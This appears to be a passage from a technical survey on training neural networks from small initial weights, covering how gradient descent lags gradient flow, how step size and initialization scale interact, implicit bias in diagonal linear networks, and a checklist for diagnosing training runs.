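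An averaged time series would hide this structure. Even if all the components are equally strong, the flow learns them one at a time, in an order that depends on the initial weights. The diagram paper predicted that an identity target would produce only one saddle, at zero, and that the flow would learn every component together. This is right for matrices, but for tensors it is at best approximately true in large models, where the drops in the loss happen close together. When p and m grow in proportion, most of the loss disappears over a time that is shorter than the wait before it by a factor of order ln p.

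One application is modular addition, for which Kunin and colleagues predicted the order of the Fourier features. With complex weights, the task is exactly a tensor with p perpendicular components of equal strength. For p = m = 128 and α = 0.005, the theory predicts that the loss reaches half its initial value at about t = 12.4, and the simulated loss stayed close to the predicted curve. With real weights, pairs of frequencies become entangled, and the sequence of drops in the loss is only a conjecture.

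The rigorous result takes α to zero first and then increases the model size, so it does not give the α required for a model of a given size. In the time series, α, p and m can change together. The series is therefore better for finding how α should scale with width, and for cases where the initial output is not small or only the average loss over many random initializations matters. The expansion in α is better for following the directions of the weights or the plateaus of a single run. It can also handle ReLU networks, whereas the diagrams require a loss that is polynomial in the weights.

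## Choosing the step size and the initialization scale together

Theories of training from small weights usually let both the step size η and the initialization scale α go to zero, and the result can depend on the order of the limits. Shrinking α lengthens the plateau, so gradient descent has more time to fall behind gradient flow. A step size that is small enough for one α can therefore be too large for a smaller α.

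### The delay on the plateau

Near zero in the two-weight example, gradient flow multiplies the weights by e^η in the time of one step, while gradient descent multiplies them by 1 + η. Descent therefore grows at a rate of ln(1 + η)/η instead of 1. At η = 0.1 this rate is 0.953, so growth by a factor of 100 takes descent 48.3 steps and the flow 46.1. In units of flow time, the delay in growing from α to order one is

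ln(1/α)(η/ln(1 + η) − 1) ≈ (η/2) ln(1/α).

At a fixed η, the delay of gradient descent behind gradient flow grows without bound as α shrinks. With η = 0.1, the delay is 0.23 for α = 0.01 and 1.8 for α = 10⁻¹⁶. The loss takes about 1.8 units of time to fall from 90% to 10% of its initial value, so in the second case the flow has almost finished this drop when descent begins it. Each weight in descent then differs from its value in the flow at the same time by up to almost 0.6.

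The two runs follow nearly the same path through weight space. If they start from a = b, they stay on the same line and pass through the same weights at different times. If they start from unequal weights of size α, their paths stay within a distance of order α of each other. Comparing the runs at equal times can therefore give a large error even when comparing them at equal losses gives almost none.

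Integrating the gradient flow equation with its first correction gives the delay of gradient descent behind the flow at any point in the run. It is about (η/2) ln(v/v₀), where v is the speed of each weight under the flow and v₀ is its initial value. The delay grows while the weights accelerate and shrinks while they slow down.

The same formula applies to deeper chains. With n equal weights, v₀ is about α^(n−1), so the delay is about (n − 1)(η/2) ln(1/α), which is twice as long at depth 3 as at depth 2. But the plateau at depth 3 lasts about 1/α, so the delay as a fraction of the plateau goes to zero as α shrinks. For η = 0.1, descent is at most about 0.4 time units late on a plateau of 99 when α = 0.01, and at most about 0.6 late on a plateau of 999 when α = 0.001. At depth 2, with the same η, this fraction approaches 4.9% as α shrinks.

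Finite steps change the path slightly when several modes grow at different rates. For pairs with target strengths 2 and 1, gradient descent at η = 0.1 multiplies the weights by 1.2 and 1.1 per step, so the stronger pair grows 1.91 times as fast as the weaker one, compared with twice as fast under gradient flow. If both pairs start at α = 0.01, the weaker pair is at 0.111 instead of 0.100 when the stronger pair reaches 1.

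This dependence can be hard to see in theorems that start from gradient flow. In *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Chen, Luo and Wang (2024) study two-layer networks of width m whose initial weights have size m^(−p), with p above ½. They prove that the first drop in the loss ends at a time of about (p − ½) ln m as m grows. At a fixed η, the delay would also grow like ln m, so whether η is small enough depends on the width. Nishiyama and Imaizumi's slides, *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, describe a search phase of bounded length followed by a descent phase of length of order ln(1/α). Only the descent phase would lengthen the delay as α shrinks.

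### How small the error bounds require η to be

The crude error bound combines the largest gradient of the whole run with the largest growth of early errors. In the two-weight example, early errors grow by a factor of up to 0.385/α, so the bound requires η to be of order α.

This is far too strict, because the gradient on the plateau is only about as large as the weights, and the errors that grow the most start out smallest. The general theorem that Elkabetz and Cohen use allows for this, since its error term can vary with time. An error made at time s is proportional to ηv(s) and grows by the factor v(t)/v(s), so v(s) cancels, and summing the errors gives a bound proportional to ηt times the current speed v(t). At the end of the plateau, t is about ln(1/α), so η only has to be of order 1/ln(1/α).

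The table shows the step sizes that keep gradient descent within 0.1 of gradient flow at equal times. Both bounds use constants measured on the flow's path, so the strictly guaranteed step sizes are somewhat smaller. The last column comes from the delay formula.

| α | Crude bound on η | Bound using the local gradient | η at which the gap is about 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻² | 0.0048 | 0.043 | 0.10 |
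| 10⁻⁴ | 0.000048 | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00000048 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

The end of training sets a separate limit on η, which small initial weights loosen. They lead to the flattest solution, a = b = 1, where η only has to be below 1. Gradient flow started at a = 1.94 and b = 0 instead leads to a = 2 and b = ½, where the sharpness is 4.25 and η must be below 0.47.

### Finite steps change the effective initialization

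With many features, the step size can also change which solution training finds, and shrinking α does not necessarily remove this effect. Theorists have analyzed this effect in diagonal linear networks, whose coefficients are βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. When α is small, gradient flow approaches the fit with the smallest ℓ₁ norm, which is often sparse, with few non-zero coefficients. When α is large, it approaches the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

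Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, extend this to finite steps. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss in βᵢ. Each step multiplies uᵢ² − vᵢ² by 1 − η²gᵢ², as in the two-weight example. Apart from a correction discussed below, descent ends where gradient flow would have ended from an effective initialization αᵢ,∞, given by

αᵢ,∞² = α² exp(−Gainᵢ), where Gainᵢ = −Σ ln|1 − η²gᵢ²| ≈ η²Σgᵢ²

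and the sum runs over all steps. For small α, the final coefficients then approximately minimize

Σ (ln(1/α) + ½Gainᵢ)|βᵢ|.

An equal gain for every feature only strengthens the preference for a small ℓ₁ norm, while an unequal gain penalizes some features more than others.

Even and colleagues prove that, for η below a limit that depends on the data, the total gain is of order η ln(1/α) times the smallest ℓ₁ norm of any solution that fits the data. Both terms in the bracket above therefore grow like ln(1/α), and their ratio depends on η but not on α. The result is the plain ℓ₁ norm if η goes to zero first, but it can be a weighted ℓ₁ norm if α goes to zero at a fixed η.

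In the experiment with 20 examples, 30 features and 3 non-zero true coefficients, larger steps worsened the solution from full-batch descent and improved the one from single-example stochastic descent. At the start, the full-batch gradient is roughly proportional to the true coefficients, so the gain falls mainly on the features in the sparse solution. Single-example gradients have a similar average squared size in every coordinate, so their gain is nearly uniform. For Gaussian inputs, the total gain is proportional to η divided by the batch size.

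Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, had already derived the effect of noise in a continuous-time model. In that model, noise multiplies α by

exp(−2η·hᵢ·∫L dt),

where hᵢ is the mean square of feature i and L is the loss. Slower training therefore gives a smaller effective initialization. To test this, they computed the effective initialization from a stochastic run that began at α = 0.01, then started full-batch descent from it. The second run reached approximately the same solution as the first. Adding random noise to the labels strengthens the effect, although too much can stop training from converging.

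Noise can also take a network out of the lazy regime. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026), a network trained with noisy labels starts from a standard lazy initialization and leaves the lazy regime during the first phase of training.

Even and colleagues neglected one term in their formula, a shift in the starting point by at most about α². In *Mind the Drift*, Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) show that this shift can matter when steps are large. It creates a preference for one sign of each coefficient, which they call the drift. If the gradient keeps pushing a coefficient upward, the drift lowers the penalty on positive values, which offsets part of the gain. In each step, it offsets about 7% of the gain when η|gᵢ| = 0.1 and 34% when η|gᵢ| = 0.5. At the edge of stability, where the gradient changes sign at every step, successive contributions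 to the drift nearly cancel, while the gain keeps growing.

A three-feature problem from their paper shows what happens at that point. Its two examples have inputs (√2, 0, 1) and (0, √2, 1), and we set both targets to 1 here. Every exact fit has the form (x, x, 1 − √2x). The sparse fit (0, 0, 1) has the smallest ℓ₁ norm, but its sharpness is at least 2, while the fit (0.71, 0.71, 0) can have a sharpness of 1.41. At η = 1.2 the threshold 2/η is 1.67, so descent cannot settle at the sparse fit. It can settle only at fits where x is at least 0.40, so the third coefficient is at most 0.43.

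A limit on sharpness can also favour sparse solutions. In *Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* (2022), on non-centred data, a large step size moves training from the lazy regime to one that favours sparsity, even where gradient flow would stay lazy. The proof bounds the weighted ℓ₁ norm of any minimum at which gradient descent can stably settle. So we can't tell whether large steps help without knowing the data, the initialization and the batch size.

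For stochastic descent in high dimensions, *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) keeps the step size η fixed, with a suitable scaling, and lets the number of features d grow instead of letting η go to zero. It proves that, with a fresh Gaussian example at each step, the loss approaches a deterministic curve, with an error of order at most d^(−ε) over a fixed span of time, for any ε below ½. The plateau outlasts any fixed span as α goes to zero, so the order of the limits in d and α matters here as well.

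Training time also constrains the choice. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) studies the exponential loss, which has no minimum at finite weights. With this loss, the solution that descent favours depends on both α and how far training has reduced the loss, and some of the limiting behaviour appears only at extremely small losses.

### How small α must be in practice

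The expansion needs the initial output to be small, so deep networks can start from fairly large weights. For example, a chain of eight weights, each equal to α = 0.2, has an initial output of about 0.000003.

In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) subtract the initial output from the network's output and divide the result by a constant R, which they vary from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. For a chain of L weights that start at 1, a large R is equivalent to starting the weights at α = R^(−1/L) and dividing the step size by R^(2/L). In a four-layer chain, R = 10,000 corresponds to α = 0.1.

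They trained multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers with plain stochastic gradient descent, using new or randomly altered images throughout. At large R, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped, sometimes in several steps. Early loss curves for different values of R coincided when plotted against ηk/R, where k is the number of steps. The leading-order flow predicts this scaling for three or more layers, so it describes early training better than one would expect for networks this complex.

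In the feed-forward networks, the largest usable step size η grew like R^(2/L), and the smallest η that made progress in T steps grew like R/T. In terms of the initialization scale α, the upper limit is a constant, and the lower limit is of order α^(−(L−2))/T when L is above 2. In that case, if α is small enough, no step size is both stable and large enough to leave the plateau in T steps.

For a chain of L equal weights with target 1, the largest stable step size is about 2/L. Combining this with the escape-time formula gives the smallest initialization scale α from which gradient descent can escape within 10,000 steps.

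| Depth L | Smallest usable α | Initial output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.00015 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6 | 0.09 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 0.2 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The step budget therefore allows a clear plateau at any of these depths, but separating modes of similar strength may need a smaller α than the budget allows.

In these experiments, the drop that ended the plateau also raised the sharpness to about 2/η. At such large step sizes, gradient flow can be accurate throughout the plateau and fail soon afterwards. Given enough training, networks with large R did as well as or better than those with R = 1, with little further gain beyond some point. Earlier studies that trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset had found that performance fell at large R.

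Linear-network experiments use similarly modest reductions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) trains networks of width 12 from weights with a standard deviation of 0.024, a twelfth of the usual 0.29. For one figure, it uses 0.083 so that the network learns different modes closer together in time.

Language models have residual connections and normalization layers, so the simple expansion around zero does not apply to them directly. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) still found, in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, that smaller initial weights changed how these models trained. They compared initial weights with a standard deviation of d^(−1/2), the usual choice, and d⁻¹, where d is the input width. At a width of 2,048, these are 0.022 and 0.00049. With the smaller weights, the effective rank of the weight matrices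 fell steeply early in training and later rose, which resembles the early alignment in simpler networks. With the usual weights, the rank began high and declined slowly.

The smaller initialization lowered the validation loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. Part of the reason for the smaller improvement was the constant of 10⁻⁵ that the normalization layers add to the variance of their inputs. When the weights are very small, this constant exceeds the variance and hides the change in scale. Reducing the constant to 10⁻¹² and adding gates to the attention heads restored the benefit in the larger model. On eight benchmarks, the modified 1.5-billion-parameter model had an average score of 25.0 with the smaller weights and 22.5 with the usual ones.

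Initial weights smaller than d⁻¹ made the loss worse, because the layers then added too little to the signal passing through the residual connections. These results support using smaller initial weights than usual in language models, but not the limit α → 0.

The standard initialization scale is sometimes small enough to produce the qualitative behaviour of small initialization. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (2025) reports two-stage training from weights about 400 times smaller than standard. The same two stages appeared at the standard scale, with a shorter initial wait and slower alignment. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that smaller initial weights strengthen alignment only slightly. In its perceptron trained on CIFAR-10, the layers were less balanced at step sizes above and below η = 0.01, so the two-weight example is not a reliable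 guide to how step size affects balance in standard networks.

Changing α can also have irregular effects. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), very small initial weights produced each algorithm in about half the runs, and very large ones almost always produced the algorithm that fails on longer lists. Some intermediate scales favoured one algorithm and some the other. *Get rich quick* (2024) cites earlier evidence that the relative sizes of the layers and the effective rank of the initial weights matter as well as their overall scale.

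### A checklist for a training run

Four checks show whether the two approximations suit a given run. Each check uses the same random seed and begins with full batches if possible, on a subset of the data if necessary.

1. **Halve η and double the number of steps.** Compare the runs at equal flow times t = kη. If the error is proportional to η, the original run is about twice as far from gradient flow as it is from the new run. If the difference does not shrink by about half when you halve η again, the step size is still too large for a small-step approximation. With random batches, halving η also reduces the noise. Halving the batch size too keeps their ratio fixed, which helps to separate the effect of noise from that of step size.

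2. **Halve α by multiplying all the initial weights by ½.** If the leading term has degree 2, the plateau should lengthen by ln 2 divided by the growth rate, which takes it from 4.6 to 5.3 in the two-weight example. At degree 3 it should double, and at degree 4 it should quadruple. If it hardly changes, the run probably does not start near the assumed saddle, and an output bias or a normalization layer may be the reason. If it changes by the wrong amount, α may be too large or the assumed degree may be wrong.

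3. **Compare the paths separately from the escape times.** Match the runs by loss and compare the directions of their weights. If the directions agree but the times do not, the discrepancy is mostly a delay, and the first correction to gradient flow should remove most of it. If the directions differ after halving η, finite steps or noise are affecting which features grow. If they differ after halving α, several modes are probably growing at similar rates, and the theory of one dominant direction does not yet apply.

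4. **Track the sharpness S throughout the run.** If ηS reaches 2, switch from gradient flow to a model of the edge of stability. If it starts above 2, simulate gradient descent directly. The loss curve is no substitute for this measurement. Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, trained a ten-layer convolutional network with 128 channels whose loss did not rise early in training until the initial ηS was about 37. In a wider five-layer network, it rose at 2.8.

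If a series of runs with decreasing α must match gradient flow at equal times, η should shrink at least as fast as 1/ln(1/α). If only the order in which features appear matters, a fixed η may be enough, as long as the third check still passes at the smallest α.
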